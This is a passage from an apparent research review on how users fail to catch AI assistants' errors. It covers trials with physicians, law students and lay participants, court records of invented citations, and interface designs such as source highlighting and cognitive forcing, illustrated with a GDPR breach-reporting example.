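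| LSAT, probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The correction rates for the puzzles, 16.2 and 37.5 per cent, did not differ significantly between displays (p = 0.055), and neither did overall accuracy. The puzzle results are therefore weak evidence that explanations make errors harder to notice or that probabilities make them easier to notice. Cohen and colleagues did not calculate in advance how many participants they needed, so a larger trial could settle the question.

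On the LSAT questions, participants who saw model-written explanations were significantly more accurate than those who saw any other display. They were also the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60 per cent, although they left more than half of its wrong answers uncorrected. The evidence that explanations improved correction is less certain than the evidence that they improved accuracy, because Cohen and colleagues give identical test statistics for the two results and one set is probably a copying error.

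### Whether users can check the explanation

Explanations may have helped on the LSAT because users could check them. An LSAT question contains all the facts needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the question. Cohen and colleagues suggest a related reason, which is that the LSAT questions and explanations are both in words, while a written explanation of a picture puzzle has to be translated back into shapes.

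This would also fit the other experiments. Kim and colleagues' participants had to open a source to check facts about Brazil, unless the explanation contradicted itself. When it did, they agreed with fewer wrong answers. The explanation group in the CSIRO experiment could not open the article. Marusich and colleagues' participants could check whether an explanation described a student's study time correctly, but they could not use the table to check whether that student had passed.

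But being able to check an explanation is not enough. Participants could check the expert-written LSAT explanations against the same questions, yet these explanations helped much less than the model-written ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2 to 76.9 per cent, although participants could have used the sources to check the explanation.

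The contrast between puzzles and logic questions could also have other causes. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and from ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT, so their quality may have differed. Cohen and colleagues say that their design cannot separate these causes. A direct test would give people the same explanations, with and without the text needed to check them.

For the laptop question, a display based on this idea would put the explanation next to Article 33(1), so the officer could see that the explanation leaves out the exception. However, the low click rates are a reason to doubt that the officer would compare the two.

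### When the right response is "I don't know"

Most of these experiments made participants choose an answer. At work, an officer can also decide that there isn't enough information yet, for example because nobody has confirmed that the lost laptop had strong encryption. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether advice makes people less likely to withhold an answer in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

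In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. Some had access to advice from a language model that got nearly all these questions wrong. When accuracy did not affect their pay, participants without AI declined 17 to 44 per cent of the questions, depending on the experiment, while those with AI declined 1 to 6 per cent.

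Participants got 27.5 per cent of the questions right without AI and only 9.2 per cent with it, even though they answered more questions with it. The AI's advice must therefore have replaced some answers that would have been correct, as well as leading people to guess. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

Three of the experiments also tested paying participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one. Among participants with AI, this incentive raised the share of right answers from 7 to 11 per cent to 14 to 17 per cent. Those who could choose whether to ask for advice also asked less often. But participants with AI still declined to answer no more than 8 per cent of the questions, compared with 21 to 41 per cent for people with the same incentive and no AI. The effect was just as strong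 when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

Marcoccia and colleagues chose a model that was almost always wrong so that following it could not be a sensible shortcut. Their results don't show how people behave with a tool that is usually right. They also didn't test sources or explanations, so it isn't known whether a citation would make people more willing to decline to answer. A company can test this by including questions that can't be answered from its documents and offering "not enough information" as an answer.

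### Learning that an assistant is wrong

People might become more cautious as they gain experience with a tool. As mentioned earlier, Jones and colleagues found that people grew wary of an always-wrong assistant only if they learned the right answer after each question. The assistant's arguments also mattered. In an experiment with 420 students, some discussed the questions with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint stating its answer. On the last question, the assistant contradicted a correct answer that the student was confident in. It persuaded 42 per cent of the students who had talked with it and 17 per cent of those who had seen only a hint.

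Even with feedback, people remained easy to persuade on subjects they knew little about. In an earlier experiment, the last question was one the student had been unsure of. By then, students had seen the always-wrong assistant make four errors and had seen the right answer each time, but it still persuaded 61 per cent of them. An assistant that had always been right persuaded 95 per cent. Officers usually ask about unfamiliar rules, so having seen an assistant's past mistakes may protect them less than a company would expect.

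Prior knowledge helped students tell good arguments from bad ones. When the assistant disagreed with them on the first question, which they felt sure about, it persuaded 84 per cent of them when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. On questions they were unsure of, it was about equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong. This supports the idea that explanations help people who can check them, since checking an argument takes knowledge as well as access to the text.

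The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students, who had little to lose from a mistake.

### What users check in real conversations

Outside the laboratory, many answers mention an authority without linking to a source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations with assistants. Among answers that made a checkable claim and got a relevant reply, 31.9 per cent mentioned research, experts or another authority, but only 1.33 per cent contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because the software that detected mentions of authority was right in only about two-thirds of the cases that a reviewer checked, and the saved conversations may have lost some links that users saw.

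Users questioned 28.7 per cent of these answers in their next message, by asking for support or disputing the claim. Most of this questioning came from a minority of conversations. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, the tenth with the highest rates of questioning had rates of about 71 per cent or more. These high rates were more common in technical help and information seeking than in writing tasks.

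The wording of an answer was only loosely related to what users did next. Answers that mentioned an authority, refused part of a request or suggested checking were more likely to be followed by both requests for support and objections. Expressions of uncertainty were weakly associated with requests for support, more clearly so in technical help. Answers with links were followed by more questions and objections than answers without them, but the links may not be the cause, since answers may include links mainly on disputed topics.

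The records leave out clicks and any searches outside the conversation, so an officer who opened Article 33(1), found the 72-hour deadline and moved on to the next question would count as accepting the answer without checking it.

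## Evidence from physicians, lawyers and compliance staff

In the most detailed trial with professionals, physicians made better decisions after seeing an assistant's answers and citations. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, they often abandoned a correct answer. The evidence on lawyers and compliance staff comes mostly from ratings, interviews and court records, which don't show how often professionals catch a tool's mistakes.

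### Forty-six physicians and CORA

Chanda and colleagues built CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant) to answer questions about skin disease. It searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, checks whether the passages it finds are sufficient, and searches up to two more times if they aren't. An open model, Llama-4 Scout, then chooses one of the answer options and lists the passages it used.

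The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. Every question had three steps:

1. The physician chose an answer alone.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, and marked each passage as supporting or not supporting that answer.
3. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

CORA gave no written explanation, so the passages were the only support it offered for its answer. Software highlighted the sentences relevant to the question or to any of the options. The software was not given CORA's choice, which kept it from highlighting only the words that matched that answer. The display left out the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so physicians had to judge the text rather than its source's reputation. They got no feedback, and the invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

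Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent before they saw CORA's answer to 82.6 per cent afterwards. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across all 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

### Citations that look convincing

The average hides two opposite effects. The table covers the 219 decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. The first column of results is relative AI reliance (RAIR) and the second is relative self-reliance (RSR), the measures of good switching and good resistance introduced earlier:

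| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's right answer | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Physicians who saw support in the citations were much more likely to switch, whether CORA was right or wrong. They were also worse at telling when it was right. The discrimination score $d'$, calculated from these counts, was 0.34 when physicians saw support and 0.99 when they saw none.

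Three physicians each rated the citations for 192 of the questions. The published percentages imply that CORA got 24 of these wrong, and that for 11 of them, most of the raters saw support in at least one citation. Never opening the sources, as is common among users, can't explain the physicians' mistakes, because each physician had to rate every passage. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed for a correct answer.

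Still, the physicians' judgement of the citations was informative. In these disagreements, CORA was right 84 per cent of the time when physicians thought the citations supported its answer and 67 per cent when they didn't. Physicians gave the right final answer in 141 of the 219 cases. If they had switched to CORA's answer whenever they saw support and never otherwise, they would have got 146 right.

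Accepting every answer from CORA would have given 171 right answers. The physicians missed 61 corrections and made 17 harmful reversals by following wrong advice, so in this trial they lost more right answers by relying on CORA too little than by relying on it too much. But accepting every answer would have caused 48 harmful reversals, making it the worse policy if a harmful reversal is more than about twice as serious as a missed correction.

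Physicians gave up 23 right answers, 17 of them after CORA gave wrong advice. In the other six cases, CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer, and the physician changed it anyway. Unconvincing citations may have made those answers look doubtful, but the published results don't show whether this happened.

Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. That may be true for these exam questions, but it isn't true when the law changes, because an outdated article can fully support a deadline that is now wrong.

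### What the CORA trial leaves open

The physicians themselves rated how well the passages supported CORA's answer, and they did so after seeing the answer. They were instructed to ignore whether they thought it was correct, but a physician who already found it persuasive may have read the passages more generously. The trial therefore shows that perceived support predicts switching, but not that it causes switching.

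No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so most of the improvement may have come from the answers themselves or from a second look at the question. A comparison group would have been feasible, because retrieval did little to improve the answers. It raised Llama 4's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points on the larger set of questions from which the researchers drew the sample.

The figures for resisting wrong advice are based on only 23 and 25 decisions. Their 95 per cent intervals are 17 to 53 per cent with perceived support and 79 to 100 per cent without it. Since the intervals don't overlap, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

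The choice of questions also favoured the tool. Chanda and colleagues used only the 45.5 per cent of the original set for which CORA rated the evidence it had found as sufficient. Physicians in a clinic would also ask questions whose answers aren't in the documents, and CORA might then cite weaker passages.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, whose lay participants agreed with fewer wrong answers when sources were available. But that study compared answers with and without sources, while the CORA analysis compared citations that seemed supportive with citations that didn't. Sources could reduce over-reliance on average and still increase it when they make a wrong answer look well founded. Testing this would require randomly assigning both right and wrong answers to have supportive citations, merely related ones or none.

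### Other trials with physicians

A Spanish trial included a comparison group that never saw the tool's suggestions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a random selection of these consultations, an assistant that drew on more than 1,000 clinical guidelines displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons, along with suggested questions and examinations.

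Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. At least one was right in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it. The first diagnosis was right in 57.0 per cent with the assistant and 47.8 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took 10.7 per cent longer with the assistant.

The software also generated suggestions in consultations where physicians couldn't see them, so Cusacovich and colleagues could measure how often physicians made the same mistake as the assistant without its influence. When the assistant was wrong, 38.8 per cent of first diagnoses matched its suggestion when the suggestion was hidden, and 55.8 per cent when it was visible. Without this comparison, a researcher might have blamed the assistant for all of the matching mistakes, although most would probably have happened anyway. The 17-point difference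 was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a large effect.

The trial can't show whether the reasons displayed with the diagnoses helped, because no group saw the diagnoses alone. The cases were deliberately difficult, and physicians in both groups had to work without reference materials, so the benefit in an ordinary clinic could be smaller. One of the researchers works for the assistant's vendor.

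Wrong advice can mislead physicians even when it cites no sources. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which a model's mistakes misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy. According to Chanda and colleagues, the trial showed physicians no evidence alongside the advice. They also cite a radiology study in which heatmaps on X-ray images made radiologists defer faster to both right and wrong diagnoses.

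Sánchez concludes that AI hasn't yet improved open-ended diagnosis, citing a trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74. The model alone scored 92 per cent. But Sánchez's literature search ended in August 2026, a month before Cusacovich and colleagues published their results. The comparison groups may explain part of the difference, since the physicians without GPT-4 could use conventional reference materials.

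Other clinical research has focused on trust, which is a weak guide to reliance. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) is a randomised evaluation of UroBot, a urology chatbot that includes references in its answers and shows previews of the source text.

### Highlights in legal summaries

Research on highlights for legal readers predates current language models. *Towards Explainable AI* (2021), a study from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, asked reviewers to check machine-written summaries of legal texts. Reviewers saw the source document with no highlights, with highlights based on the summarisation model's attention scores, or with highlights on wording it shared with the summary.

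Reviewers were significantly faster with the attention highlights, but not with those based on shared wording. They also preferred the attention highlights, partly because they could use them to add material to the summary. Highlights based on shared wording can only mark what the summary already contains, while attention highlights can also mark something it leaves out, such as an exception.

Participants also reported more trust in the model, but none of these results shows whether they caught more errors in the summaries. Attention scores often don't reflect how a model produced its output, so reviewers may have liked the highlights for marking useful passages rather than for showing where the summary came from. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its model only summarised documents and couldn't answer a lawyer's questions.

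Williams notes that existing studies of newer legal tools measure how often particular tools fail, but not how likely a lawyer is to catch the failure. The error rates reported earlier therefore can't be used to calculate how many mistakes lawyers miss.

### What court records show about checking

Court decisions provide evidence of checks that failed or never happened. In 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, has since collected mainly decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented content. It excludes most cases in which this was only alleged, and is not meant to count every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

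The database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). An earlier analysis on Social Science Space described explosive growth in 2025, but the numbers have since fallen. There were 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, which had more than five weeks left. Recent figures may still rise as people refer more decisions to the database.

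Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models. People don't seem to be using AI less. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints, in which software flagged about 1 per cent of complaints from 2023 as containing AI-generated text and about 18 per cent of those from 2026. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier.

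The decline doesn't show that people check more carefully. A fake citation enters the database only if a tool invents it, the person filing misses it, and a court notices and writes about it. Suppose people prepare 10,000 filings with AI, and 10 per cent of the drafts contain a fake citation. If filers miss one in five of these and courts write about half of those they receive, the database gains 100 entries. Now suppose better models reduce the share of drafts with a fake citation to 4 per cent, but filers miss two in five. The database gains only 80 entries, although filers miss fake citations twice as often as before.

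The count is also limited evidence about lawyers in particular. Hicks reports that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a case or may lack access to a legal database. The count also leaves out mistakes that filers caught in time. Courts can detect an invented case more easily than a real one that doesn't support the argument, so the database probably undercounts real cases cited for points they don't support. According to Social Science Space, invented citations are the most common type of error in the database, followed by misrepresented precedents and false quotations.

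The cases show that people may not check a citation even when it looks precise. Searching for the case name would have exposed many of the invented citations, but some lawyers signed the filing without searching.

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 law students in India. Those who had come across invented citations several times rated how often they checked citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. John and colleagues suggest that students start checking after a bad experience, but it's just as plausible that students who check more find more fakes. The survey also relied on students' own reports of how often they checked.

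Of the same students, 81.6 per cent knew that submitting invented cases to an Indian court could lead to contempt proceedings, but 71.1 per cent had no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

### Interviews and surveys on compliance work

For *Towards Human-Centered RegTech*, Hu, Yao and Lu (2025) interviewed 24 professionals from law, healthcare, technology and other fields between July and September 2024 about the compliance risks of language models. Participants said they treated every output as an unverified draft and checked it. One analyst said the tool was "just adding to my 'auditing' workload". Participants also complained that they couldn't trace outputs to the data behind them.

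These accounts explain why professionals might want citations, which could make answers quicker to check. But Hu and colleagues warn that participants may have misremembered their behaviour or described it too favourably. The lay participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment opened sources for only about a quarter of the answers that had them. Usage logs would show whether professionals open them more often.

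Interview participants also removed names, altered facts or gave the model fewer details to protect confidential information. Citations cannot correct for this. If an officer asks about the lost laptop but leaves out that it was encrypted, the answer will not take the encryption into account. Article 33(1) might fully support that answer, and the officer could still report a breach that the exception covers.

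Explanations of individual clauses have had one small test with people who turn regulations into software. Nair and Anish (2026), in *From Regulation to Requirements*, built a tool called Reg2Req. It uses GPT-5 to turn clauses of the GDPR and the EU's AI Act into requirements for software, each with a plain-language explanation and a link to the original clause. They surveyed 25 practitioners, mostly software developers and requirements engineers, who rated five requirements first without and then with the explanations:

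| Measure | Before the explanation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding (1–5) | 3.29 | 4.17 |
| Confidence in acting on the requirement (1–5) | 2.44 | 3.42 |
| Share of ratings in which participants saw a concern or ambiguity | 40.0% | 59.2% |

The last row is the most promising because the explanations seem to have led people to question the requirements more, even as their confidence rose. But Nair and Anish did not measure whether those concerns were justified or whether participants could tell a correct requirement from a wrong one. Everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the improvement may have come from reading the same requirement twice.

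Higher confidence could be a problem if the requirement is wrong. Six requirements engineers separately rated everything the tool had produced. For the GDPR, the explanations scored 4.92 out of 5 for clarity, but the requirements scored 3.74 for correctness. Correctness was lowest mainly where exceptions or conditions applied, or where a clause granted a right without specifying what the software should do. One requirement was for the system to respect the conditions in two other paragraphs, but it didn't include those conditions.

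Some participants in the survey said the explanations reduced their need to consult the regulation. That saves time when a clause is simple, but it removes the best chance of noticing a missing exception. Participants rated links between clauses the least useful of five supporting features, at 3.48 out of 5, although such links can lead to an exception in another article. They gave 4.64 to the view that traces each requirement to its source clause. They rated these features from screenshots, without using them for a task.

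Neither the interviews nor the survey tested whether highlighting a clause helps compliance staff reject a wrong answer. The CORA trial comes closer because its passages had highlights, but all the physicians saw them, so the trial can't show what effect they had.

### Whether expertise protects users

Physicians at every level of experience were more accurate with CORA. Twenty of them were at least ten years past residency, and three were still residents. These gains don't show whether the more experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

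CORA was right in about 87.5 per cent of the decisions in its trial. Applying the earlier accuracy formula to the trial's rates suggests that physicians who were right on more than about 93 per cent of questions alone would become less accurate with CORA, if their errors were independent of CORA's and they kept relying on it in the same way. This is only an estimate, because the errors weren't quite independent in the trial. A compliance tool could likewise make a generalist more accurate and a data protection specialist slightly less accurate.

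Compared with the people in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, the physicians were more willing to take advice and somewhat better at judging it:

| Group | Adopted right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Discrimination ($d'$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians using CORA | 64% | 65% | 0.74 |
| People in the ten datasets | 34% | 80% | 0.43 |

Expertise may explain part of the difference, but the tasks, tools and displays also differed. No experiment described here gave experts and lay people the same questions, answers and sources.

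How well people catch wrong answers may depend as much on whether the source settles the question as on who reads it. In the CSIRO experiment, participants with three passages detected about 81 per cent of wrong answers about scientific articles, while the physicians resisted 65 per cent of the wrong answers that contradicted their own correct ones. These percentages are only roughly comparable because they cover different kinds of cases. But the CSIRO participants could often find the exact fact in the text, such as where a study took place, whereas the physicians had to decide whether a general passage about a disease established the answer for one patient. Checking the 72-hour deadline is like the first task, and deciding whether the lost laptop puts anyone at risk is more like the second.

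Expertise may also fade with regular use of AI. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which physicians look for growths that can become cancer. After AI became routine, physicians working without it found such growths in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent. The study had no control group, so other causes are possible. If professionals who rely on cited answers lose skill in the same way, they will become less able to notice when a citation doesn't support its answer.

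## Designing the display so that users catch errors

A display can make an answer easier to check or make users stop and think before they accept it. Experiments give some support to both approaches, but designs that mainly make users more cautious also lead them to reject correct answers.

### The source, a summary or a verdict

For the laptop question, a tool could show the words of Article 33(1), a summary of them, or a verdict such as "supported". A verdict is the quickest to read, but the officer has to rely on the model that produced it.

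In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested what an AI assistant should show people checking facts in AI outputs. The assistant's help made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its explanation, confidence and verdict. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. In the CSIRO experiment, passages also helped users catch errors more than an explanation did.

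One reason may be that checking takes effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people weigh this effort against the benefits of checking, whereas many researchers had attributed over-reliance to mental shortcuts that people can hardly avoid. They tested this in five experiments in which 731 people had to find which of a maze's four exits was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze, and the route crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

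The drawn route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where finding the exit without help took the most work. It made no clear difference in small mazes, as predicted, or in medium ones, despite a prediction that it would help. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to check and worked no better than showing no route. When the software coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, the 15 participants who saw this version accepted no wrong answers. In another experiment, raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

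Mazes are a favourable case because the explanation always contained a visible error, such as a crossed wall. An answer that leaves out the exception for low-risk breaches contains no such visible error. Still, the account could explain why so few people opened sources in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Printing the relevant sentence next to the answer lets users read it without opening the source.

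Designers need to be more careful with graphics. *VArify* (2026), which describes a visual tool for checking answers about food science, cites a study in which even experts trusted wrong answers too much when the answers came with a helpful-looking diagram.

### Marking each claim

A single mark for the whole laptop answer can't show that Article 33(1) supports the deadline but not the unconditional "yes". Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built an interface that works claim by claim for questions about scientific papers:

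1. Before anyone asks a question, a model extracts the claims in each paper, and software finds the sentences that support them.
2. When a user asks a question, one model writes the answer and another splits it into claims.
3. The software matches these to the claims in the papers and flags evidence that has no close counterpart there.
4. The screen lists the relevant claims from the papers, in teal if the answer includes them and in red if it leaves them out.

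The red list is the most useful part for legal work because it could show the officer a missing exception, but only if the software finds that exception first. In two tests, the extraction step recovered 62 and 88 per cent of the reference claims.

Twenty-six NASA researchers used PaperTrail to edit one 300-word draft written by a model, and an interface with ordinary citations to edit another. They trusted the model less with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7) than with citations (4.22). Yet they changed the drafts about equally little, with final texts scoring 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with citations on a scale where 1 means no edits. They also rated PaperTrail less usable.

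Time was part of the problem, because PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a new question and participants had been told to aim for 20 minutes per task. More than half mentioned time pressure. The experiment also measured reliance by how many words participants changed, not how many errors they fixed, so someone who corrected one false figure would score almost the same as someone who corrected nothing. The experiment therefore leaves open whether marking claims helps people catch errors.

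Marks can also be wrong. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that verify citations, found that checking with language models is useful mainly where errors are common or a person reviews the flags. Where errors are rare, most marks can be false alarms, as the earlier calculation from Verma's results showed. A mark should therefore read "no supporting passage found" and open the closest passage, so that the officer can judge whether it supports the claim.

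Few users have time to check every claim. In the test of *U-Lens* (2026), participants had five "verification credits" per answer and had to choose what to check. A company could use the same task to find out whether its marks lead officers to check the duty to report or only the deadline, which is easier to confirm.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people at the moment of decision so that they think the problem through. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs are long-standing examples in medicine. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. Participants saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

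Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table combines these three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another:

| Measure | No AI | Shown immediately | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
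| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Rated the system as complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but left overall accuracy almost unchanged, so participants must have answered fewer questions correctly when the AI was right. If exactly a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, accuracy on those questions would have fallen from about 72 to 67 per cent. Even with forcing, participants did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

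Participants who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, they chose both the right ingredient and the right replacement 11 per cent of the time with forcing, up from 2 per cent without it. For the others, the rate rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance.

The designs have different drawbacks. A button takes one click, while a 30-second wait on 20 questions a day adds up to ten minutes. Deciding first takes as long as the officer needs to form a view, and the officer may then stick to a wrong one. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tests the idea in AI-assisted writing, warns that too much interruption can lower performance and trust.

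As *VArify* points out, forcing encourages people to reflect without showing them where the error is. The physicians who used CORA always answered first, but still gave up correct answers when the citations seemed to support a wrong one. A prompt to decide first is therefore more likely to help if the officer can read the full clause at that point.

### Disclaimers, highlighted words and hidden answers

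Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three cheaper changes to the answer itself. Their 400 participants answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o in one of four forms:

- the plain advice
- the advice with a fixed disclaimer, which reminded users to verify it
- the advice with its least probable words in red or pink
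- an argument that implied the answer without stating it

The first two columns of figures show the LSAT results when the participant and the model disagreed. Advice counted as unhelpful if following it would not have improved the participant's answer, including when both were wrong. The last two columns use these rates to calculate how many good decisions people would make in 100 disagreements if the advice helped in 50 or 80 of them:

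| Form of advice | Followed helpful advice | Rejected unhelpful advice | Good decisions, 50 helpful | Good decisions, 80 helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 55 | 62 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 64 | 68 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 57 | 54 |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 63% | 61 | 59 |

Highlighting words and hiding answers made people significantly more likely to reject unhelpful advice. They also followed helpful advice less often, although that drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real, both designs would do harm with a tool that is usually right.

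The disclaimer added little time and was the only change that significantly improved the balance between good and bad reliance, but it did so only on the two LSAT questions, not on the jars. Final LSAT accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a fixed warning, so a short experiment may overstate its value in a tool that officers use every day.

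Participants took longest when the display hid the answer. In the jar task, they had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. Relative to the time they spent on their first estimate, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw it plainly, and some ignored it.

### How finely to mark uncertainty

Highlighted words had a different effect in an experiment by Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty marks. The others saw a single score for the answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or shading on each word:

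| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 67.4% | 55.7% | 65.7% |
| One score per answer | 65.7% | no significant change | 61.7% |
| Score per reasoning step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 64.6% |
| Shading per word | 73.0% | no significant change | 64.8% |

Shading made people agree with the AI more often, with no sign that this depended on whether the AI was right. The diagram reduced link clicks, and web searches fell from 34 to 25 per cent of questions. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or the time people took. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people who saw the diagram felt able to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. That would save time if the scores were reliable, but models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. The three displays used different methods to calculate uncertainty, so level of detail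 may not be the only cause of the differences.

Word-level uncertainty is a poor guide to whether the law supports an answer. A model can assign a very high probability to the token "72" even after the law has changed. It can also split the probability between "within" and "no later than", although the choice makes no difference to the officer. Shading uncertain words also can't show that the answer has left out an exception.

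Confidence labels can also mislead users. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each, with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons or no indicator. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. People rated answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those marked as low-confidence at 3.62. Right answers also scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so an arbitrary label affected people's judgement as much as whether the answer was right.

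The differences between types of indicator were small, and they disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Warren and colleagues measured impressions, so their results don't show whether anyone would have acted differently.

The eight interviews suggest one reason why percentages help so little. Participants took confidence to mean different things: the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was right, how closely it matched its source, or proof that the system had already checked it. Someone who thought the system had already checked the answer would have little reason to open Article 33(1). Participants preferred sources that opened within the page to pop-ups, and liked seeing the exact excerpt because it made checking easier.

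### Evidence against the answer, or no answer

Showing evidence against an answer should make users less likely to accept it without thought. Villavicencio and colleagues tested a diagram that did this to some extent by labelling each argument as supporting or attacking the main claim. People who saw the diagram checked fewer outside sources and were no more accurate. The diagram also displayed uncertainty scores, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the opposing arguments.

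A tool can also point out which missing facts would change its answer. Reinhard, Li and colleagues built this into a prototype for customer support, described in *Design Features for Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI) Systems in Knowledge-Intensive Service Work*. The prototype looks for similar cases and extracts the details that matter most, such as a software version. In the laptop example, those details would be the encryption and the backup. They evaluated the prototype by asking eight people to think aloud while using it, which can't establish whether such prompts prevent errors.

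When no passage supports an answer, the tool could decline to give one. This might counter the effect that Marcoccia and colleagues found, in which people with AI advice almost stopped saying "I don't know", but none of the experiments described here tested it. However, if an automatic check wrongly found no support, the tool would withhold a right answer. A safer design withholds only the unsupported conclusion and still shows the closest passages.

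### The laptop screen, redesigned

The original screen said "Yes", gave a deadline and linked to Article 33(1). A better one would show the following, in this order:

1. The full sentence of Article 33(1), with the deadline in one colour and the exception in another.
2. The version: "GDPR, text in force on 5 December 2026".
3. Two questions that the documents can't answer: "Was the disk strongly encrypted, and is the key safe?" and "Is there a usable backup?"
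4. A prompt to decide first: "Must you report this loss? Yes / No / Not enough information".
5. The assistant's answer, which appears once the officer has chosen.
6. The limits of the search: "Searched: EU legislation and company policies. Not searched: national law, guidance from authorities, IT department records".

The answer itself would consist of three separate claims:

- If you must report the loss, the deadline is 72 hours after you became aware of it, where feasible. (Article 33(1))
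- Whether you must report it depends on the risk to the people whose data was on the laptop. The documents don't settle this.
- You must keep a record of the breach in either case. (Article 33(5))

The last claim requires the software to fetch paragraphs linked to the one it found. The table gives the reason for each choice and the evidence behind it:

| Choice | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
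| Full clause on the screen | The officer can check the answer without opening a link | Experiments by Jain and colleagues and at CSIRO favour source text over explanations |
| Exception in its own colour | Highlighting only words that match the answer would miss it | Indirect: making errors visible worked in the mazes of Vasconcelos and colleagues |
| Version date | An outdated article can fully support a wrong deadline | None; a precaution |
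| Questions about missing facts | The duty to report depends on them | A prototype by Reinhard and colleagues, with no test of errors |
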